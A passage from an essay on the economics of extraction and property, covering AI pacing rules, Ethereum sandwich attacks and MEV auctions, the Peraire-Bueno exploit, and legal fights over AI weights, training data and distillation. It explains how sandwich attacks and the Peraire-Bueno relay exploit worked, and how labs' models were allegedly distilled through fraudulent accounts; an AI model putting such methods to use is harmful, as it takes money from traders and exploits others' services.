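Whatever Amodei's motives, a rule can slow a dangerous race and protect incumbents at the same time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposed law would cover only companies at the frontier. This partly answers the objection that it would protect incumbents, though a start-up would come under the law as soon as it caught up.

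The agreement also needs someone to enforce it, since each laboratory would gain by breaking it. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. By November Amodei was also asking for a law, arguing that a single company could endanger the public by refusing to comply. But President Trump had pushed back against the calls for a slowdown, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

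One of Amodei's proposals would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successor. This would slow the race by limiting how many generations of models a company could build in a year. It would reduce the value of a small lead less than a batch auction does, because a company that finished training two weeks before its rival would also finish waiting two weeks earlier.

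## Extraction by transaction order on blockchains

Governments could impose a rule on stock exchanges or AI laboratories, but a public blockchain has no government of its own. It has only thousands of computers that each check every entry in a shared ledger against the same published rules. Ethereum, which opened in 2015, is the best-known blockchain that can run programs. Its users own a currency called ether (ETH) and tokens such as USDC, whose issuer promises to redeem each one for a dollar.

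A user who wants to swap USDC for ether sends a signed instruction, or transaction, to a smart contract, a program on the ledger that runs exactly as written, mistakes included. Her transaction first waits in a public queue, the mempool, where anybody can read it. The computers that keep the ledger are called validators, and the owner of each has deposited at least 32 ETH. Every 12 seconds the software picks one validator at random to add the next block of transactions, and that validator decides which transactions go in and in what order. Once the other validators have accepted the block, no court can make the ledger reverse it, though a court can still order a person to give something back.

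Ethereum protects possession well. Nobody can spend a user's tokens without her secret key, whereas the farmers of Migori could have their tomatoes stolen. The price a user gets in a trade is less secure, because it depends on which transactions come before hers.

### What the order is worth

Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available to whoever chooses which transactions go into a block and in what order. In the definition that Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the research, take as standard, *s* is the state of the ledger, *A* is the set of waiting transactions, and *σ* is any ordering of some or all of them. Then

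MEV(*s*, *A*) = the largest value of profit(*s*, *σ*) over every possible *σ*.

People collect less than this in practice, because they miss opportunities, pay fees and get in one another's way.

Some of this profit comes from arbitrage and liquidation, which benefit users. If ether costs 2,000 USDC in one pool and 2,050 in another, an arbitrage trader profits by buying in the first and selling in the second, which brings the two prices together. Liquidation protects lenders. A lending contract holds the borrower's collateral, and if the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay the loan and take the collateral at a discount. Bots may still waste effort racing to be first in both activities, as fast traders do on stock exchanges.

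A sandwich attack only takes. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, charges no fee, and always keeps the product of the two amounts constant. A user who puts in 100,000 USDC raises the pool's USDC to 2,100,000. The pool must then hold 952.4 ETH to keep the product the same, so she receives 47.6 ETH. An attacker who sees her transaction in the queue can buy just before her and sell just after:

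| Step | USDC in the pool | ETH in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Attacker spends 100,000 USDC | 2,100,000 | 952.4 | He gets 47.6 ETH |
| User spends 100,000 USDC | 2,200,000 | 909.1 | She gets 43.3 ETH |
| Attacker sells his 47.6 ETH | 2,090,498 | 956.7 | He gets 109,502 USDC |

The attacker gains about 9,500 USDC and ends with no ether, so later changes in its price don't affect him. The user gets 4.3 ETH less, worth about 8,700 USDC at the starting price. The people who supplied the pool's tokens lose the remaining 800 or so.

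She can limit the damage by setting a minimum amount she will accept. If she refuses anything more than 1 percent below the 47.6 ETH she expected, the attacker can spend only about 10,300 USDC before her trade fails, and he makes about 1,050 USDC. *The Walls Have Ears* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the most profitable attack pushes the user exactly to her limit. A tight limit also makes her trade fail when the price moves without an attack, so many people set a loose one. In March 2025, a trader swapped 220,000 USDC for USDT, another dollar token, and received only about 5,000 USDT because of a sandwich attack, according to *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026).

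### Bidding wars and block auctions

In August 2014, a year before Ethereum opened, a trader who called himself pmcgoohan described on Reddit how the order of its transactions could be exploited for profit. Until 2022, miners ordered Ethereum's transactions and usually put those with the highest fees first. A bot that spotted a profitable trade would offer a higher fee to get ahead, and others would outbid it. Philip Daian and colleagues documented these bidding wars in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) and found more than $6 million of profit from arbitrage that bots had completed within single transactions.

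The bidding wars protected nobody. They were less wasteful than Tullock's contests in one respect, because the winning bids went to miners instead of disappearing. The waste came from the losing transactions, which failed but still took up block space and raised everyone else's fees.

Daian and colleagues also saw a danger to the ledger itself. If an old block contained a profit larger than the cost of mining it again, miners would have a reason to rewrite recent history and take the profit. Everybody's record of ownership would then be secure only if the last few blocks contained no profit that large.

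Flashbots, a research company that started in 2020, moved the bidding out of the public queue. With its MEV-Boost software, searchers look for profitable trades and offer to pay for a place in the block. Builders assemble whole blocks and bid to have them published. A relay passes the bids to the validator but keeps the contents of the blocks secret. It reveals the contents of the block with the highest bid only after the validator has signed that block's header, a short summary. Roughly 90 percent of Ethereum's validators used the software in 2024, according to CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024).

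The auction keeps validators from seeing searchers' and builders' trades in advance and copying them. It also lets the owner of a single validator earn from MEV without knowing how to find it. It does not protect the user whose trade is sandwiched, and part of her loss goes into the winning bid.

Validators collect most of the money bots extract, at least on Polygon, a separate blockchain. Bots there can either bid in an auction or flood the network with copies of the same transaction. In *Unpacking Maximum Extractable Value on Polygon*, Vostrikov, Madhwal and colleagues (2025) examined 23 million blocks from January 2023 to October 2024. Bots extracted about $12 million through arbitrage, and validators received over 75 percent of the extracted value in bids and fees. Most bots preferred flooding, and only 13 percent of the $12 million came through the auction.

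Builders and relays gained power. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* that three builders produced nearly 80 percent of Ethereum's blocks between late 2023 and early 2024. A relay can also ignore a bid or fail to deliver a block, and the Ethereum protocol cannot detect either failure.

The proposal EIP-7732 removes the relays by writing the auction into Ethereum's own rules. Builders commit to a bid and a hidden block, the validator picks one, and the protocol makes the builder pay even if he never reveals the block. Validators and builders no longer have to trust a middleman, but users are as exposed to extraction as before. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, validators received 95.4 percent of the value of each block, and a few efficient builders dominated the auctions. Inequality of profits,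 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84, compared with 0.17 in a network where validators build their own blocks. This comparison does not show that the proposal would be worse than MEV-Boost.

### Private queues

A user can also keep her transaction out of the public queue. On Ethereum, she can send it to builders through a private channel or use an order-flow auction, which shows some details of her trade to searchers and lets them bid to trade immediately after her. The auction forbids sandwiches and returns part of the winning bid to her. These channels protect her only if the people running them are honest and careful. They also strengthen the largest builders, because users prefer to send their trades to a builder who wins often, and the extra trades help that builder win more. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (Hu and Ruan, 2026) lists this as a drawback of private relays.

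Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, checked how well such arrangements work on six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. They looked for traders who bought and resold nearly the same amount in one pool within a few blocks, with someone else's purchase in between. To avoid counting ordinary fast trading, they kept only bots that made at least 100 of these apparent sandwiches, profited on at least 60 percent of them, and devoted at least a quarter of their trades to them.

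| Blockchain | How transactions reach a block | Whom the user has to trust | Sandwiches | Attackers' profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Straight to the next few validators | Those validators | 28,042,725 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Public queue, first come, first served | Whoever records the order of arrival | 38,567 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Private channels and order-flow auctions | Builders, auction operators and searchers | 30,607 | $254,566 |
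| Base | Private queue with one operator | The operator | 1,889 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | Private queue with one operator | The operator | 0 | – |
| Monad | Straight to the next few validators | Those validators | 0 | – |

*Monad's figures start in November 2025, when it opened.*

Nearly all of the money was taken on Solana, although each sandwich attack there earned only about $12. Solana's trades are "protected" only in a loose sense, because its designers left out a public queue mainly for speed. In the first half of the period, a minority of validators took part in a disproportionate share of the attacks, which suggests that they leaked or misused what they saw. From 2025, the victims were instead concentrated among users of particular trading applications.

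The Solana Foundation supports validators by lending them its own tokens. In June 2024 it removed some validators that had taken part in sandwich attacks from this programme. This is a punishment by peers, like the merchants' boycotts in earlier sections. It protects users without charging them, but also lets the foundation decide who counts as an honest validator. The removed validators lost income but could still produce blocks. The removals may have deterred attackers, who later shifted towards applications, but the attackers may just have found an easier source of information.

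Ethereum's private channels did much better than Solana, but they still leaked information about users' transactions. Some order-flow auctions revealed enough for seven bots to attack users. The network also sometimes discarded a block after broadcasting it, which exposed the private transactions inside, and 93 bots used them to carry out another 2,576 sandwich attacks. Attackers in private channels could rarely place their trades right next to the victim's, and fees took 59 percent of their gross profit.

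One of the study's four researchers works for Flashbots, which runs an order-flow auction, though the findings are not favorable to that product. The study's filter misses occasional attackers, so its counts are probably too low.

Tron tries to remove the auction by processing transactions in the order they arrive. Attackers cannot pay to move ahead, but bots got ahead by sending their transactions along faster routes. The rule therefore restored the race for speed, which favours whoever has the best connections.

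Encryption can hide transactions until their order is final, after which a committee decrypts them. This would protect users on a blockchain that adopted it, because sandwich bots could not read their pending transactions. But it would give the committee power, since enough members acting together could read every transaction early.

Li and colleagues found a way round these defences. When a user moves money from one blockchain to another and swaps it on arrival, the first blockchain often publishes the details before the second has received the order. An attacker can then buy on the second chain in advance, without seeing its queue. Using data from two services that make these transfers, from late 2022 to April 2026, they estimated that such attacks earned about $560,000. Ordinary sandwiches against the same kind of trades earned under $6,500.

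Sandwich attacks are much rarer on rollups, which are networks that process transactions cheaply and then record the results on Ethereum. A single company usually runs the sequencer, the computer that orders a rollup's transactions, and nobody else can see its queue. Gogol and colleagues examined five rollups, including Arbitrum and Base, from January to September 2025. Simple detection methods flagged many sandwiches, but over 95 percent of these failed basic checks, and the median one lost money. They calculated that an attacker who had to guess would position both trades correctly 5 to 20 percent of the time. A trade would have to exceed about $1,500 to $3,000 to be worth attacking, but the typical trade was between $200 and $1,200.

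One of the checks by Gogol and colleagues is doubtful. They assume that an attacker does best by spending half as much as his victim, but in the pool with 1,000 ETH, an attacker's profit rises with his spending until he reaches the victim's limit. Two of them also work for Zircuit, which runs a rollup. But the main result looks sound, because Heimbach and colleagues used a different method and found no persistent attackers on Arbitrum and very few on Base. Gogol and colleagues warn that sandwiches could return if rollups adopt public queues or order-flow auctions, or attract larger trades.

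### Disputed totals

Published totals for MEV range from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions, largely because researchers count different things. The $6 million in *Flash Boys 2.0* covers one kind of arbitrage. Christof Ferreira Torres and colleagues found $18.4 million of profit from front-running in over 11 million Ethereum blocks. Mancino and Sevim cite about $675 million for arbitrage and sandwich attacks on Ethereum before validators replaced miners in 2022, and $233.8 million for trades between Ethereum's pools and ordinary crypto exchanges from August 2023 to March 2025.

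Mancino and Sevim regard these figures as lower bounds, since many strategies escape detection. The rollup study shows that a careless method can also greatly overcount. Even an accurate total is a poor measure of predation if it includes arbitrage, because some of the money pays for keeping prices consistent across markets. The $345 million on Solana is more worrying than a larger sum from arbitrage would be, because nearly all of it came from users who got nothing in return.

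### An auctioneer or a stationary bandit?

Olson's theory of the stationary bandit helps explain why auctions ended the fee wars but not sandwich attacks, although his bandit ruled by force and nobody forces traders to use Ethereum. In the theory, a bandit's restraint depends on a lasting monopoly of theft. A validator's monopoly lasts 12 seconds, and it may then wait months for its next turn. If it spares a trader and she keeps trading, other validators will get nearly all of the benefit.

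Large builders fill blocks every day, so they have more reason to care whether users leave. But they must also outbid one another. Wang and colleagues describe a block with room for three transactions. Four users offer fees of 30, 20, 15 and 5, and an attacker could gain 50 from the trade of the user who offers 5. An honest builder takes the three highest fees and can bid up to 65. A predatory builder takes the 30 fee, the victim's trade and his own attack, and can bid up to 85. The validator accepts the higher bid without seeing why it is higher, so a builder who refused to attack anyone would lose that block, however much he cared about Ethereum's future.

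The auction therefore provides a regular income like a settled ruler's, but without such a ruler's restraint in taking it. It resembles the Stuart kings' sale of monopolies, in which the crown took a payment and the buyer recovered it from the public.

A rollup's operator fits Olson's description better. It alone controls transaction order, expects to keep that control, and takes a fee on every transaction, so a sandwich attack that drives away a regular user costs it future income. The absence of persistent attacks on Arbitrum is consistent with this, though the small size of most trades on rollups also helps explain it. Users can move their money to a rival network, which Olson's farmers mostly could not do with their land. If the operator began to attack users, they could see the trades on the ledger, but their main remedy would be to leave.

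### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from three sandwich bots in 12 seconds. They had set up 16 validators and waited for one of them to get a turn to propose a block. Then they sent eight bait transactions, each an offer to buy rarely traded tokens, and the bots arranged to buy before each transaction and sell after it.

MEV-Boost should have hidden the bots' plans until the brothers' validator had committed to the block. According to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, the validator signed an invalid header, and the relay failed to check it and revealed the block's contents. Ethereum rejected the invalid block, which left the brothers time to publish their own. They kept the bots' purchases in it but replaced the bait with large sales of the same tokens. The bots paid high prices for tokens that were almost worthless after the sales.

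Ethereum's rules punish a validator that signs two blocks in one turn. The other validators expelled the brothers' validator, and it lost about 1 ETH, then worth $1,800. Even losing all 16 validators' deposits would have cost the brothers roughly $920,000, less than 4 percent of the gain. The network's penalties were far too small to deter anyone from taking this much, whether or not it was theft.

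Federal prosecutors in New York charged the brothers with wire fraud and money laundering in May 2024, arguing that the bait and the invalid signature were deceptions. The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported. She acquitted them on 16 November 2026. The US Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors cannot appeal such an acquittal after a hung jury, so the case is over.

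According to a law firm's article, Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), Clarke reasoned that wire fraud requires a false statement that matters, and the brothers had made none. In offering the bait, they had promised the bots nothing about what else the block would contain. Prosecutors had not shown that a validator's signature was a promise to publish a valid block. It could equally have meant that the validator would either propose the block or pay the penalty of 1 ETH.

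The brothers' supporters went further and argued that code is law, meaning that if the software lets a transaction succeed, the transaction is within the rules and there is nothing to prosecute. Blockworks, a crypto news site, reported that the crypto policy group Coin Center told the court that only the software's rules limit what validators may do. A defence lawyer compared the scheme to stealing a base in baseball. The code-is-law argument has some appeal here because the losers were themselves running sandwich attacks and had relied on software, not law, to protect them.

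Clarke described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", but Protos' *Code is Law* notes that she did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime. In 2025 another New York judge overturned the conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had drained more than $100 million from a lending platform called Mango Markets by manipulating a token's price. His wire fraud conviction also failed for lack of a false statement. But according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), the commodities fraud and manipulation charges failed because prosecutors had not shown that the crimes took place in the court's district. That ruling leaves open whether the law against market manipulation applies to such schemes.

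Ethereum's community has not always treated code as law either. In 2016 somebody used a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO to drain about a third of its ether, without breaking any rule of the software. Most of the network adopted a new version of the ledger that gave the money back. A minority objected and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, which still exists.

Steptoe suggests that clearer rules or binding terms of use might have made the brothers' conduct look more like the fake orders that American law punishes on regulated exchanges. A relay could publish such terms for the validators that use it. The terms would help prosecutors protect builders and searchers, including searchers who run sandwich bots, but the users those bots attack would need a separate rule.

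## Property in things that can be copied: weights, data and code

Ethereum's software stops people from spending the same token twice, which makes a token as scarce as a coin. Most files have no such safeguard. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file, and a thief who copies the file leaves the owner's copy intact. Economists call such things non-rival, because one person can use them without leaving less for another.

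Copying, unlike stealing tomatoes, can benefit one person without taking anything from another. Suppose a student copies an e-book that sells for 300 shillings but is worth only 100 to her. She would never have bought it, so she gains 100 and the author loses nothing. But if readers who would have paid 300 copy it too, the author earns nothing and may not write another.

A field needs an owner partly because two families cannot plant the same row, and partly because nobody would weed a field if others took the harvest. Only the second reason applies to a file, since many people can use copies of it at once, and it applies only until someone has made the file.

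### Paying for a file and letting people use it

The economist Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a conflict between spreading information and rewarding the people who produce it. Once information exists, it should cost no more than the expense of sending it, because a higher price excludes people who could have used it. But nobody earns anything by producing free information. Patents and secrecy let inventors charge, and the better this protection works, the less people use the invention.

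An example with hypothetical numbers shows both problems. An invention cuts the cost of making a part from 60 to 50. The number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price, so they buy 40 at a price of 60.

| Who controls the invention | Price | Units sold | Inventor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and any firm may use it | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| An inventor who licenses it to competing firms | 60 | 40 | 400 |
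| A monopolist with no possible rivals | 75 | 25 | 225 |

The independent inventor charges a royalty of 10 a unit, which leaves the price at 60. The monopolist gains less, 225, because the invention raises his earnings from 400 to 625. If the research costs 300, only the independent inventor does it. If it costs 420, neither does, although free use would be worth 450 to buyers.

Arrow concluded that competition encourages invention more than monopoly does, but still too little, and that governments and other non-profit bodies should pay for much research. But he assumed that the monopolist had no rivals to fear. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may invest more than a newcomer if inventing first would keep the newcomer out.

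Information is also hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge its value until she has seen it, and by then she has it for free. AI companies avoid this by selling a model's answers and keeping the weights. But Arrow noted that using information productively always reveals some of it, and a rival can learn from a model's answers.

Michele Boldrin and David Levine argued in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) that inventors seldom need patents or copyright, because copying takes time and the inventor can profit from the head start. Their best-known example is James Watt, whose steam engine patent ran from 1769 to 1800. Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades after it expired. George Selgin and John Turner replied that the patent did not cover the high-pressure engines behind much of the later progress. Boldrin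 and Levine's argument is weakest for products that are expensive to develop and quick to copy, such as drugs and AI models.

Too many owners can also keep people from using something. In the early 1990s the legal scholar Michael Heller saw Moscow kiosks full of goods in front of empty shops. Several agencies and firms held rights over each shop, and any of them could keep it closed. Heller called this an anticommons in 1998. Suppose 100 people would pay between 1 and 100 dollars for a program. A single owner does best by charging 50 dollars, and earns 2,500. If nine people each own an essential part and set their own fees, each charges 10 dollars, so the program costs 90 and only about ten people buy it. The owners earn 900 dollars between them, so both they and the buyers are worse off.

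An AI model may use work that belongs to millions of owners. If a developer needed permission from 1,000 of them, and each independently had a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be 37 percent. Needing many permissions is sometimes less of an obstacle in practice. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that patents would block medical research, but a 2005 survey by John Walsh and colleagues found that hardly any academic researchers had given up a project because of a patent, and that many ignored patents.

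Firms that own personal data may share too little of it. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) model firms that refuse to sell data because a competitor might use it to overtake them. A carmaker's driving records could make every company's cars safer, but the carmaker gains by keeping them to itself. If consumers owned the data, they could sell it to several firms, and the outcome in the model would be close to ideal. Jones and Tonetti accept in a shorter article, *Consumers should own their data*, that cars might then cost more, because buyers now give up exclusive rights to their data in part exchange for a Tesla.

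*Is data nonrivalrous*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, objects that these conclusions depend on how the model defines data and rivalry. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues raised a different problem in 2022, that one person's data often reveals things about her friends, which lets a buyer pay each of them very little. The European Union has tried something similar to the proposal. Since September 2025, its Data Act has let the user of a connected car or tractor send the data the vehicle generates to another company, although that company may not use it to build a competing vehicle.

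### Weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. They take up about 700 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can transfer in an hour and a half.

Companies that sell access to their models keep the weights on their own computers. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers its first LLaMA model on request, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a company's weights and doubted that any company could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states.

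Trade-secret laws in the United States, the European Union and China let an owner sue a thief if the secret had commercial value and the owner took reasonable steps to protect it. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. These laws do not stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently, and a court can do little once thousands of strangers have downloaded a stolen file.

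Copyright might reach those strangers, but it is doubtful that it covers weights. It protects human creative choices, and although engineers choose a model's design and data, software sets the weights. Meta sent copyright takedown notices after the LLaMA leak, but no American court has settled whether weights qualify. In 2025 a Beijing court relied on unfair competition law instead, holding the maker of a photo app liable for copying the structure and parameters of a Douyin model that turns faces into cartoons.

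Courts also disagree about whether weights contain the works a model learned from. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, which users could retrieve with simple requests. If other courts adopt the Munich view, publishing or selling weights could infringe the copyright of everyone whose work a model has memorized.

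Some companies give the weights away. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify it, sell it or use its answers to train another model. Meta kept more control and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence.

### Training data

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much the copier took and the effect on the work's market.

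In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library was not, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic settled the authors' lawsuit for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had claimed 91 percent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, and some authors and publishers who left the settlement are suing separately, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright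 Settlement*.

American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work wilfully copied, so damages for those books could have been between about $360 million and $72 billion. Alsup had also accepted Anthropic's buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. At $20 a copy, one copy of each book in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million. His ruling therefore makes piracy very expensive, but a company that buys and scans a book owes its author nothing beyond the price of one copy.

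ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers, lost a similar argument. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, the research service ROSS wanted to replace. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court decision. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) recounts that Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence. A contractor then wrote about 25,000 practice questions for ROSS, many of them taken from headnotes, with passages from court decisions as answers. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in September in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) that copying 2,243 headnotes in this way was not fair use.

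According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the judges thought ROSS had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw. ROSS could have trained its software on the court decisions, which are free, but found the headnotes easier. The judges also considered harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

That last argument can become circular, because an owner loses a possible fee whenever someone copies a work without paying. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected it for this reason in June 2025, when he ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. But he warned that authors might win with better evidence that a flood of machine-written books would reduce their sales.

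The appeals court distinguished ROSS's tool, which only returned existing passages, from models that write new text. The main case about such models, which news publishers and authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, is pending in New York. In September the US Justice Department filed a brief arguing that training is generally fair use. Twelve Democratic members of Congress complained that the department had not consulted the Copyright Office or the patent office, according to Boursorama's *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé par le ministère*. In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

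The European Union set its rule in advance, in a 2019 directive. Anyone may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved that right. Research institutes may do so even if the owner has reserved it. Since August 2025 the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations and publish a summary of their training data. The Munich judges held that the directive's exception does not cover lyrics a model has memorized.

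China has no general exception for text mining. Rules issued in 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to use training data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. In 2024 a Hangzhou court held a platform liable because its users had made and shared models that generated images of the superhero Ultraman, but the court was more lenient about the use of works in training.

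Some owners are selling or restricting access to their content without waiting for courts. News Corp licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, by default for new customers. It also began testing a system that charges crawlers per page. Like barbed wire on the Plains, these controls could make a weak legal claim worth much more. But they fail against crawlers disguised as human readers, and a small site has little power to bargain over the price.

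### Code, including code that nobody wrote

Copyright protects the text of a program but not what the program does. Open-source programmers use this protection to give everyone advance permission to copy their code, on certain conditions. Some licences, such as the MIT licence, require little more than keeping the author's name on the code. Others, known as copyleft, require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms. An American appeals court confirmed in 2008 that authors can enforce such conditions through copyright.

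AI weakens copyleft by making it cheap to rewrite code. Before AI, a company that wanted to avoid a copyleft licence usually had to pay programmers who had never seen the original code to write a replacement. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains the text-encoding detector chardet, released a version he had rewritten with Claude and changed its licence from copyleft to MIT. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well for the rewrite to count as independent work.

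Code written by AI may not belong to anyone. A federal appeals court in Washington held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to have copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office says that writing a prompt is not enough, though a person can own what she selects, arranges or rewrites. EU law likewise requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized a man's copyright in an AI-generated image because he had refined his prompts and settings, but later Chinese courts refused protection to people who could not show comparable effort.

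A company can keep machine-written code secret, but if it publishes code that no person shaped, competitors in the United States may copy it freely. This favours companies that hide their code over those that share it.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, records its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains the student to produce similar text. The developer does not need the teacher's weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model.

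*What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic made accusations in February 2026, and American agencies followed in September. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. If an average answer ran to 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $15 per million tokens, all 16 million would cost $1.2 million. A seller who charges by the answer therefore earns very little from answers that help train a competitor's model, though the competitor still has to do the training.

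In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with their government's knowledge, and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's report had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

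Outsiders cannot check the agencies' detailed account of DeepSeek, which lists models and skills, and some of it does not fit the dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 using models including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, but those two came out after the original V3 and R1, though they may have helped with later updates. The list also includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, although the campaign supposedly ended in mid-2025. One of the models Moonshot used was gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released under a permissive licence.

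DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers in 2025 that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though V3 had learned from web pages that probably contained AI-written text. China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and accused the United States of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that American companies themselves trained on pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as early training data.

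Some of what the Chinese companies allegedly did was plainly predation. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports Anthropic's claim that such operations can involve stolen payment cards and login credentials. A developer who pays for an account and breaks its terms has broken a contract, which is a weaker complaint than theft. Some developers buy records of other people's conversations with a model and may never have accepted any terms.

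Copyright gives the laboratories little help here, because a model's answers usually have no human author. ROSS trained a competing product partly on its rival's text, much as a distiller does, but copyright covered that text because human editors had written it. Authors would say that the laboratories' chatbots, trained on their work, compete with them in the same way. The laboratories answer that their models make something new, but a Chinese company whose student model learns new skills could say the same. China's revised competition law, in force since October 2025, forbids companies to obtain a competitor's data by fraud or by getting round technical barriers. A Chinese court that applied it evenly might rule against the companies the American agencies accuse.

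In practice the sellers defend themselves. The agencies advise them to vary their answers, show less of the model's reasoning and quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Warning signs include use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. Honest customers who use the model heavily could show the same signs and, if switched, would pay full price for worse answers without knowing it or being able to object.

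### What each rule rewards

The rules differ in how far they reward building, copying, hiding and suing:

| Rule | What it makes profitable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and trade-secret law | Building, then hiding | A leak can end the protection, and rivals repeat the same research |
| Contract terms | Building and selling access | They do not bind people who never agreed to them |
| Copyright that requires a licence for training | Owning old works and suing | Newcomers cannot get permission from everyone |
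| Fair use or a mining exception | Copying in order to build | Authors earn little, and some stop publishing openly |
| Paid crawling | Publishing behind a fence | Disguised crawlers get in free |
| Copyleft | Building on shared code | AI can cheaply rewrite the code |
| Open release | Copying, and selling something that goes with the file | The maker needs another source of income |

Suing can benefit a company even before a court decides who is right. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020, and ROSS shut down early the next year, saying it could not afford the case. The appeals court ruled more than five years later. A start-up with a good defence but no more money than ROSS would have failed too, so unclear law favours whichever side can pay its lawyers for longer.

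### What stays scarce

If the head start lasts long enough, builders may not need much legal protection. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag for the best open models from all countries at only about three months. Both estimates rely on test scores, which can overstate the ability of a model trained to imitate a leading one.

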